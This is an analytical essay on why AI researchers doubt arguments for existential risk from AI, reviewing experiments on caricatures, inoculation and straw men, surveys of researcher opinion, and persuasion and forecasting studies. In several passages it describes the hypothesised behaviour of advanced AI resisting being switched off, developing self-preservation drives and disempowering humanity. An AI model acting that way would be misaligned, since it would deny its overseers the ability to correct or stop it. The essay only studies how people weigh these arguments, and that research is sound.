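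Some people outside the safety teams are also concerned. Coxon worked on training models. Nicholas Joseph, who runs the early stages of training at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the July letter that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". David Clyde, who does similar work at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But we can't tell from a handful of people whether their views are typical among their colleagues.

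Only a representative poll could show what people inside the leading labs believe, and nobody seems to have published one for the staff of any frontier lab. The large surveys of the wider field reach too few of these people to report on them separately. Field has proposed that the US government's AI testing centre run a standing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the top companies, so that officials could learn what the researchers expect "separate from what their companies say in public".

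An anonymous poll would be cheap by the standards of this industry. A random sample of 400 employees could show, to within about five percentage points, what share put the risk above 10 per cent. If the pollsters asked a second random group the same question on the record, the difference between the two results would show how much people soften their words, if at all. The companies would have to supply the staff lists, and employees would have to trust that the anonymous poll really was anonymous.

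## How could hearing a caricature change what a researcher believes?

A bad argument for a claim isn't by itself evidence against the claim. If somebody tells a researcher that AI is dangerous because robots will come to hate us, and the researcher sees that this is silly, that alone shouldn't change how likely the danger seems. But people don't always react that way, and sometimes they are right not to. Psychologists have studied several ways a bad argument could make a listener more doubtful, though mostly with students and paid online participants.

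### "If there were a better argument, I would have heard it"

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a strong argument for AI risk exists, and then hears only weak ones for several years. If no strong argument exists, this is very likely, say 95 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, a weak argument sounds strong. How the researcher should revise the 30 per cent estimate depends on how often people hear only weak arguments when a strong one does exist.

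If a strong argument exists, suppose a researcher still hears only weak versions 20 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 subjects like this one, a strong argument exists for 300, and the researcher hears only weak versions for 60 of those. No strong argument exists for the other 700, and the researcher hears only weak versions for 665 of those. So the researcher hears only weak versions for 725 subjects, and a strong argument exists for 60 of them. Hearing only weak versions should therefore lower the researcher's belief that a strong argument exists from 30 per cent to about 8.

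Now suppose public discussion filters out the strong versions of the arguments, so that people miss them 90 per cent of the time. The figures become 270 out of 935, or about 29 per cent, and the researcher has learned almost nothing from years of hearing bad arguments.

The reasoning is correct in both cases, so a researcher who goes wrong has probably misjudged the filter. Within their own specialty, researchers can expect a good argument to reach them through papers and talks. The arguments for AI risk appeared mostly in philosophy books and on internet forums, while the one-liners spread much more widely. A researcher who assumes 20 per cent, which might be about right for a new training method, will be far too confident that there is nothing more to hear.

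In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested this kind of inference with a game. (This is Samuel Barnett of Princeton, not the Barnett who wrote about MIRI.) A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins a reward if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter".

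The first contestant had every reason to show the longest stick. If that stick is only 6 inches, the other four are between 1 and 6 inches, and all five probably average about 4. The 6-inch stick would be mild evidence for "longer" if the other four could be any length, because all five should then average about 5.2 inches.

The 723 participants first said which sticks they expected each contestant to show. About two-thirds expected the most favourable stick. When these people acted as judge and saw a weak stick, they moved away from the contestant's claim, to about 35 on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral. The other third thought a contestant might hold back the best stick, and they stayed at 50. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations instead of assigning them at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

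Faint praise works similarly. A reference that says only that James is polite and punctual makes him sound useless. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain this as an inference from the missing praise. The inference makes sense only if the writer knows James well enough to be aware of any greater strengths he has.

A weak argument should count against a claim only when it comes from someone who knows the best argument and wants to use it. A doubter who jokes about the Terminator may not know the best argument and certainly isn't trying to make it. A long interview with Yudkowsky comes much closer to meeting both conditions, although a speaker with a general audience may pick the paperclip story because it is easy to follow. People who are worried about AI can also give a weak argument too much weight. Someone who has heard only "we can always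 just switch it off" may conclude that the doubters have nothing better, and never look for the argument about power stations and chip factories.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI researchers make this inference. It would be fairly easy to test by asking them how likely it is that a better argument exists than the best one they have heard.

### A vaccine against the full argument

In 1961 the psychologists McGuire and Papageorgis reported that people hold on to a belief better if they have already seen a weak attack on it refuted. They compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one. The weak attack shows people that somebody might challenge their belief, and the refutation gives them a reply.

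Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. They used two beliefs that nearly all the students held: that antibiotics have been a great benefit to humanity, and that investing in education is important. One group read essays that raised and then refuted some arguments against these beliefs. Another read only arguments in favour, and a third read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs. The table gives the average strength of belief on a 15-point scale.

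| What students read first | Before the strong attack | After it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacks with refutations | 12.9 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Only supporting arguments | 13.4 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 13.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The vaccinated students' beliefs weakened the least. These students started slightly lower, probably because even refuted attacks weaken belief a little, but finished about 0.6 points above the students who had read nothing. Supporting arguments gave no protection. The results were less clear for individual beliefs. On antibiotics, where the essays were more than sixty years old, the vaccinated students did not do significantly better than those who had read nothing.

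An AI researcher might have always assumed that AI is safe and never had to defend the idea. At a conference, a speaker shows a picture of the Terminator and explains that machines have no hormones and no wish to rule anybody. The researcher now knows that some people think AI is dangerous, and has a reply ready. A year later, the researcher reads Russell's argument about a machine that resists being switched off because it has a goal to finish. The reply about hormones doesn't answer his argument, but it comes to mind first, and the researcher stops reading.

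That explanation works only if refuting one argument protects against a different and better one. Fransen and colleagues think it can, because the weak attack prompts people to think of their own reasons for the belief, and those reasons help against other attacks too. Papageorgis and McGuire studied how general the protection was in a second experiment in 1961. They wrote in their summary that vaccination "substantially reduced the effect of the subsequent strong counterarguments" (quoted in *Inoculation and prebunking*, a University of Florida web page).

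A bigger difficulty is that McGuire chose beliefs that hardly anyone questioned. Fransen and colleagues had trouble finding any. When they tested the 1961 beliefs on students, none still met the original standard, and they had to exclude 188 people who weren't convinced enough to begin with. "AI will not wipe us out" may have been close to such a belief among AI researchers in 2010. It no longer was by 2023, when the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5 per cent. Vaccination may still work on disputed questions, but this experiment can't show that it does.

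To inoculate someone against an argument, a caricature must also come with a refutation. A film poster alone only presents a weak version of the argument. People worried about AI risk can inoculate each other too. When Russell listed and refuted the silliest dismissals he had heard at conferences, readers who already agreed with him may have become more resistant to good objections. As far as I can tell, nobody has tested any of this on AI researchers on either side.

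### Do straw men persuade anyone?

A misleading summary might also simply make people think that the other side believes something foolish. Bizer, Kozak and Holterman tested this in 2009 with two imaginary political candidates, as Younis (2026) recounts in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*. Participants read the candidates' statements and said which candidate they preferred. In some versions, one candidate's statement included a straw man. Some participants were told that the candidate was running in their own state, and others that the candidate was running in a distant one.

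Bizer and colleagues found that the straw man made no difference over the whole sample. It helped the candidate who used it when the election was in a distant state, but had no effect when the election was in the participant's own state. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. They concluded that a straw man works when the audience isn't paying much attention.

When people do pay attention, caricaturing an argument can backfire. Younis wrote six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. One speaker gave two reasons for the first charity. The other then argued for the second charity, after summarising those reasons fairly, distorting them, or not mentioning them. Two hundred people rated how trustworthy the second speaker was, and another 200 rated how reasonable the reply was, both on 7-point scales. Distorting the reasons lowered the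 trustworthiness rating by 0.3 to 0.4 points and the reasonableness rating by about 0.7. The speaker was rated no more trustworthy after a fair summary than after no summary, so the study gives little support to steelmanning as a way to win people over.

These results suggest that a caricature of AI risk would change researchers' beliefs mainly when they encounter it in passing. Someone who studies protein folding and sees a joke about killer robots between two other posts has little stake in the subject, and so little reason to examine the joke closely. The same person would probably notice the distortion in a paper they were reviewing. If so, staff at the frontier labs should be harder to mislead than the rest of the field, because the subject affects their work.

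But Younis's participants could spot the distortion because they had just read what the first speaker said. AI researchers often have only the caricature, and paying close attention won't help much if they have nothing to compare it with. Aikin and Casey point out in *Don’t Feed The Trolls* that people who distort a view often attribute it to nobody in particular, with a phrase like "some say". That makes the original even harder to find. Amodei also doesn't name the pessimists he describes, though his description may be fair.

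None of these experiments involved AI researchers or arguments about AI. Voting and giving to charity are also decisions that most people expect to make without expert knowledge, but an AI researcher may feel qualified to reject a claim about AI at once.

### Guessing what colleagues think

A caricature could also change what researchers think their colleagues believe. Suppose that 36 out of 100 researchers in a department think an AI catastrophe is plausible, but only a quarter of them mention it, because the others don't want to sound like cranks. Half of the 64 doubters make jokes about it. A newcomer hears 9 people who take the idea seriously and 32 who don't, and guesses that about 22 per cent of the department is worried, rather than 36. A newcomer who is also worried then has a reason to keep quiet, and doing so makes the next newcomer's guess lower than it would otherwise be.

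These numbers are invented, except for the 36 per cent. That figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements and then what share of the field would agree. The results cover 327 researchers, about 5 per cent of those who had published enough to qualify. Of the respondents, 73 per cent worked at universities. They answered in May and June 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

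Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Somebody who put the chance at only 1 per cent could have agreed, but some respondents said that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the use. Women (46 per cent) and members of under-represented minorities (53 per cent) were more likely to agree. Nearly a quarter of respondents both thought such a catastrophe was plausible and expected NLP research to do more good than harm.

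Researchers were badly wrong about each other on the first three statements below, but almost exactly right on the fourth:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring fields | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
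| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The statement about scaling produced the largest error in the survey. Individual guesses varied a lot, but on average respondents guessed that nearly three times as many people believed it as actually did. The few respondents who were completely sure of their guesses had the largest average error.

Some of this may be guesswork. People with no idea what their colleagues think will guess about half, which is far off when opinion is lopsided. The guesses of 47 and 53 per cent seem to fit that pattern. But guesswork can't explain why respondents ranked the views in the wrong order. They thought more colleagues believed in scaling than believed that language technology would need explicit linguistic structure. In fact, 50 per cent believed in linguistic structure, about three times as many as believed in scaling.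 Respondents probably assumed that the most discussed view was also the most popular.

Michael and colleagues give a possible reason. In their survey, two-thirds of respondents thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. This is evidence that researchers can misjudge what others in their field think. Perhaps the critics don't share this view in public, or perhaps people hear them and assume they are unusual. The survey can't show which, because it didn't ask respondents whether they had spoken up.

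The survey is even weaker evidence about AI risk. The errors that Michael and colleagues emphasise are in respondents' guesses about their peers' views on methods and research quality, not catastrophe. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said AGI should be a priority for the field, and guesses showed a similar split, so researchers already knew that their colleagues disagreed. Respondents also underestimated by more than 15 percentage points how many colleagues thought NLP had been good for the world, and Michael and colleagues suspect that pessimists were getting more than their share of attention.

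If researchers misjudge their colleagues' opinions, this could change what they believe as well as what they say, because it is reasonable to give other experts' opinions some weight. Krueger, for example, took other researchers' calm as a sign that they had a good reply to the argument for AI risk.

This is the only one of the four ideas that anyone has studied with AI researchers, and only in part. Michael and colleagues measured how wrong researchers were about each other's views, but didn't test whether jokes or crude summaries had caused these errors.

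### Perhaps the doubt comes first

All these explanations assume that the caricature causes the doubt, but the doubt could easily come first. A researcher who already thinks the danger is remote has a reason to enjoy the Terminator joke, remember it and repeat it. So does one whose career would suffer if the danger were real, or whose friends all think the subject is embarrassing. The caricature would then be a result of the doubt, and correcting it would do little to reduce the doubt.

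Psychologists have good evidence that people look for flaws in arguments they dislike and accept others with less scrutiny. When Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to explain why, they wrote that it was already widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine new information.

Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, expected people to accept a political straw man as a sound argument when it supported their own side, and to notice the fallacy when it supported the other side. Participants read short political exchanges, recalled what the first speaker had said, rated the arguments and then discussed them in an interview. The researchers linked the bias to deliberate thinking rather than quick, automatic reactions. They also found that how people rate an argument is distinct from whether they can spot the fallacy in it.

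Careful thought may not protect people from caricatures. In the study with the two imaginary candidates, the straw man lost its advantage when voters paid attention. But those voters had no stake in either candidate, whereas AI researchers have a stake in whether AI is dangerous. A clever person who wants to reach a particular conclusion can use the extra thought to reach it.

This explanation fits LeCun's case better than the others do. His Facebook debate with Russell showed that he understood the argument and still rejected it, so his doubt didn't come from knowing only the film. People who call their opponents "denialists" or "doomers" may likewise have made up their minds first and started using the label afterwards.

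A caricature could be both a result of doubt about AI risk arguments and a cause of it. For example, a researcher might repeat a joke about the arguments because of mild doubts, and a student with no opinion might hear it, become a little doubtful, and repeat it in turn.

### What would tell them apart?

Asking doubters which version of the argument they have heard wouldn't show whether a caricature caused their doubt, because people who doubt for other reasons might also remember the crude version best. Similarly, a link between knowing the argument and worrying about AI risk doesn't show which came first.

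An experiment would do better. Researchers could take 400 students who are just starting in machine learning, record their views, and divide them at random into four groups. One group reads a caricature, another reads the caricature with a refutation, another reads a fair summary, and the last reads about something unrelated. A week later, everyone reads the full argument. The students give their views again after each reading. The explanations predict different results:

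| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Inference from silence | The caricature makes students think a better argument is less likely to exist, and the full argument reverses this |
| Inoculation | Students who read the refutation are harder to persuade with the full argument |
| Straw-man persuasion | The caricature affects students who skim it most, and the effect fades once they can compare it with the original |
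| Misjudging colleagues | The caricature lowers students' guesses about how many researchers worry, and real survey figures correct them |
| Doubt comes first | All four groups end up with similar views, and the students who doubted at the start think the caricature is fairer |

A hundred students in each group should be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Fransen and colleagues found for vaccination. The organisers would have to recruit many more than 400, since about half of the people who started that study were left out of its results. They would also have to tell the students afterwards which texts were misleading.

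Reading a caricature once is very different from hearing jokes for ten years, so an experiment that found no effect might only have been too short. A longer study could follow new PhD students and ask them every six months what they had heard about AI risk, what they thought of it, and what they believed their colleagues thought. If students usually became doubtful before they started repeating the jokes, that would suggest the doubt leads to the jokes. The jokes would look more like a cause if students in departments where people joked a lot became more doubtful than similar students elsewhere, provided that doubtful students hadn't chosen those departments to begin with.

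Either study would have been easier to run in 2012. Lab staff issued public warnings in 2026, so it would now be hard to find machine learning students who have heard neither the joke nor the argument.

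## Do researchers change their minds when they read or hear the full argument?

If caricatures cause researchers' doubts, researchers who know the full argument should be more worried than those who don't, and reading it should make people more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested both predictions in one survey.

Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, about 10 per cent. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included PhD students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

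They first rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Then they rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used a language model to pick out the main objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the most common ones into the statements. The table shows each group's average rating for six of the nine.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
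|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
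| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. They also tend to want AGI soon. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to protect itself and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Certain answers go together, but that doesn't mean researchers form two camps. The average academic was close to the middle of the scale on most of these statements. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, which is consistent.

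### Were the doubters less familiar with the subject?

One of the four safety terms in the survey was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term that well, so the 15 per cent is about four people.

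Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

Five per cent could still matter to an individual. If knowledge causes the whole correlation, someone who went from never having heard of instrumental convergence to knowing it well would move by roughly 0.8 points on the 5-point scale, judging by how widely familiarity seems to have varied in the sample. That could turn a mild doubter into a mildly worried researcher. Most of the disagreement would remain, because researchers who know the term equally well give very different answers.

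The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning terms, so a doubter could reply that the worried researchers are the ones who need to read more.

### The misquoted 21 per cent

The best-known number from Field's survey is wrong. According to the abstract, "only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16 per cent who knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and the true figure is probably higher, because the 63 per cent includes people who had only heard of it.

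Field made the mistake himself, and others have repeated it. The Right Questions' podcast episode *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026) repeats that only 21 per cent "had even heard of" the idea. The presenter then says that most of the people racing hardest to build AI have never heard the argument. Field's survey can't support that, because only about one in six respondents worked in industry, and he doesn't say whether any of them worked at a frontier lab. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a post that plays down extinction and emphasises nearer-term harms, uses the same wrong figure.

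Even the correct figures measure familiarity with terms more than understanding of the ideas. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Since only 37 per cent knew even a little about that term, at least 14 per cent must have accepted something like the idea without knowing much about the term.

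Field's wording of that statement is close to a caricature. The full statement is that such drives will "spontaneously emerge", which leaves out why a system would protect itself. A respondent who knew the argument well might reject the statement because of that omission. This may be why safety researchers rated it only slightly higher than academics did, even though the two groups disagreed sharply about the off switch.

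### Five minutes of reading

Field then gave each respondent one of four short texts at random and asked them to rate the statements again. One group read an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the worry about alignment. A second read part of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies. A third read part of "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The control group read a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction.

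Respondents became slightly more worried after reading, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and no text had a clearly larger effect than the others. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and groups that small can reveal only large effects. The results therefore don't show that good arguments fail to change researchers' minds. The next table gives the chance that Field would have found a significant difference between Russell's readers and the control group, for effects of different sizes. It uses the spread of answers he reports for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and assumes a correlation of 0.8 between people's ratings before and after reading.

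| True effect of the text | For example | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Every reader moves one step on the scale | About 99% |
| 0.6 points | Three readers in five move one step | About 75% |
| 0.25 points | One reader in four moves one step | About 20% |

The experiment therefore makes it very unlikely that reading Russell for five minutes persuades most researchers. But it could easily have missed a smaller effect, such as one reader in four becoming a little more worried, which would be impressive for such a short text. Field would have needed about 140 readers for each text to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size.

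He also gave people very little exposure to the argument. Only about 22 people read the text about alignment, which was an excerpt, and nobody answered their objections. Gates's interviews gave researchers much more exposure, and 51 per cent of those who answered the follow-up email reported a lasting effect.

Some of Field's respondents explained what they disliked about the text they read. One objected to extrapolating from trends, saying that by the same logic engineers would eventually make transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far below the size of an atom. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicts AGI just by extending a line on a graph. Another respondent saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

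### Why Field still blames unfamiliarity

Field concludes that doubts about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with its premises. He cites the correlation and the 77 per cent who think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. He suggests that researchers often meet "cartoonish versions" of the worry, such as the Terminator, while fewer people discuss the technical work. One respondent said the top misconception was the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

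The 77 per cent figure is weaker support than it looks, because "catastrophic risks" could include terrorists using AI to make a weapon, and someone can worry about that while rejecting every premise about AI systems with goals. Field also took his statements from researchers who had just heard the argument from Gates and still objected to it.

Field says the readings had a weak effect because people hold robust worldviews, may be defensive and find it hard to change their beliefs. He may be right, but then unfamiliarity with the argument is a less complete explanation for researchers' doubts. More reading may not help much if researchers doubt the argument because it conflicts with how they already think about AI.

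*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) overstates Field's conclusion. It says that Field "shows" that experts' disagreement about p(doom) "follows partly" from how much they have been exposed to ideas about AI safety. But Field measured familiarity and opinion at the same time, so his survey can't show that one causes the other. His results are also ratings of statements, not probabilities of doom.

### Which texts do researchers like?

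In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns tested eight introductions to AI safety on machine learning researchers for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They chose authors at random from three leading conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched the introductions. The participants rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The overall ranking combines the three ratings.

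| Rank | Text or talk | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 3 |
| 2 | Gates, talk about the interviews with researchers | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 8 |
| 5 | Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
| 6 | Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 6 |
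| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 5 |
| 8 | Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 4 |

Technical texts by machine learning researchers generally did best, but small differences in rank mean little. For example, people rated how much they liked Steinhardt's text at 5.7 out of 7 on average and Gates's at 5.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone also read the texts in the same order, so Carlsmith's may have been rated lower because it came straight after the favourite.

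The ratings measure how much researchers enjoyed and agreed with the texts, and nobody asked whether the texts had changed their views on AI risk. One reader of Gates's post pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. Something close to that may have happened, since other commenters noted that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith, who were rated lowest, are probably the most direct about it. If so, researchers disliked the argument itself rather than its presentation. Gates's talk is an exception, because it discusses alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second. But participants knew that Gates was running the study and hadn't paid them yet. Gates thought this made little difference, since they were quite willing to criticise.

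If safety advocates respond to these ratings by sending researchers only the popular texts, they could create their own caricature by leaving out the premises about power and instrumental convergence. One commenter objected to choosing arguments because they are convincing rather than because they are true. Another replied that people can honestly start with the uncontroversial parts as long as they say nothing false, and would welcome the same approach from the other side.

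Participants often criticised the texts for being speculative, dwelling on fears and lacking empirical evidence. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an AI researcher gives a historical reason similar to Krueger's: after earlier hype damaged the field's reputation, academics learned to value rigorous current results over predictions. At a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, academics were still averse to speculating about the future. A more technical text might be received better, but it would need evidence as well as equations.

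### Larger experiments, with other people

The larger persuasion experiments since then have used members of the public, not AI researchers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. In two of the experiments, this group rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe 0.25 to 0.28 points higher on a 5-point scale than people who had read nothing.

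Field's experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants read headlines, which have little room for premises. If a few alarming headlines can change people's views that much, a similar change after reading Russell wouldn't show that his reasoning had persuaded anyone.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a more casual poll by AI Impacts, suggests the same problem. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similar, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Participants rated the third most compelling argument to be a dummy, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

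When the poll listed counterarguments under each argument, the effect reversed, with 21 people lowering their estimates, 7 raising them and 12 leaving them unchanged. The sample is tiny, but it gives a reason to question the idea that better exposure would reduce doubt. A full account of AI risk includes the best objections, and some people may come away from it less worried.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a much longer presentation. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 filled in matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent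 disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

Newcomers to the argument changed their minds most often. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimates and one lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

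We would expect this pattern if hearing the argument for the first time makes people more worried and hearing it again adds little. However, the study had no control group, the speaker helped to run it, and 40 people filled in only the first survey, some of whom may have left because they weren't impressed. The "experts" described themselves as experts on arguments about AI risk, so they may not have been AI researchers. Only eight people in the whole sample were faculty or academic researchers in any subject.

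Other work measures something different from belief. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. These results are useful to campaigners, but a person can believe a message without wanting to act on it. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* asked users of a chatbot that argues for taking AI risk seriously how far it had changed their minds. Some gave it zero because they already agreed with it, and a couple of AI safety researchers responded positively, although they presumably already agreed too.

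### Why do knowledge and worry go together?

Field's correlation has three plausible explanations: learning about the argument makes researchers worry, worried researchers read more about it, or working in AI safety makes people both knowledgeable and worried.

The last of these could produce almost the whole correlation by itself. Safety researchers made up 9 per cent of Field's respondents, and their average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they had averaged 3.5 on his familiarity scale for instrumental convergence, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else had averaged 1, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.2 even if familiarity were unrelated to worry within each group. Field found −0.23. He recruited most of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship, so the size of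 the correlation depends partly on how many fellows he invited.

Working in safety explains the off-switch result less well. Practically none of the safety researchers thought that people could always turn AI off. Even if they all knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent only to about a quarter, still well below 41 per cent. The numbers are too small to be sure, but other studies with few safety researchers had similar results. The researchers Gates interviewed were slightly more likely to accept the alignment argument if they had heard of alignment before. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 9 per cent among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it.

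So a weak link probably remains among ordinary AI researchers, and the causation could run in either direction. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to learn what scalable oversight means. Causation is also unclear in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), where students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The class may have worried them, or they may have taken it because they already expected AI to become very powerful.

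The Harvard talk is the best evidence that hearing the argument can itself raise concern, but its audience was self-selected and included few academics. Before the talk, attendees who knew the most about the subject were no more worried than the others. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge steadily increases worry, though people with no interest in the danger probably didn't attend. A study of AI researchers would need larger groups than Field's and more than five minutes of reading, perhaps something closer to the long structured debate that forecasters have held on AI risk.

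Reading or hearing the full argument would probably worry some researchers who have met only a crude version of it, but it would leave many others unconvinced. Among Field's respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29 per cent still expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own.

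## What do well-informed people still disagree about?

In the persuasion experiments so far, people spent five minutes to an hour with the argument for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave 22 people eight weeks to study and debate each other's views. At the end, the two sides were still about 20 percentage points apart.

In a forecasting tournament that FRI ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) gave 0.38 per cent, and neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough. FRI designed its next study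 partly to test whether he was right.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who doubted AI risk and 11 who worried about it to take part in a project in April and May 2023. Nine of the doubters were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The doubters read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The typical doubter spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

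Afterwards, participants wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Worried participants knew that the doubters thought extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for the risk is mostly theoretical. The doubters could explain instrumental convergence and why competition might make AI companies careless. One doubter, whom FRI calls Blake, wrote the worried side's case in character, complaining of the doubters' "smug dismissiveness".

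Caricature can't explain much of a disagreement between people who can summarise each other's arguments. But some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without quite seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

| Median forecast | Doubters | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
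| The same: final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Losing control to AI didn't count by itself, so these forecasts can't be compared directly with the 5 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, which included permanent disempowerment.

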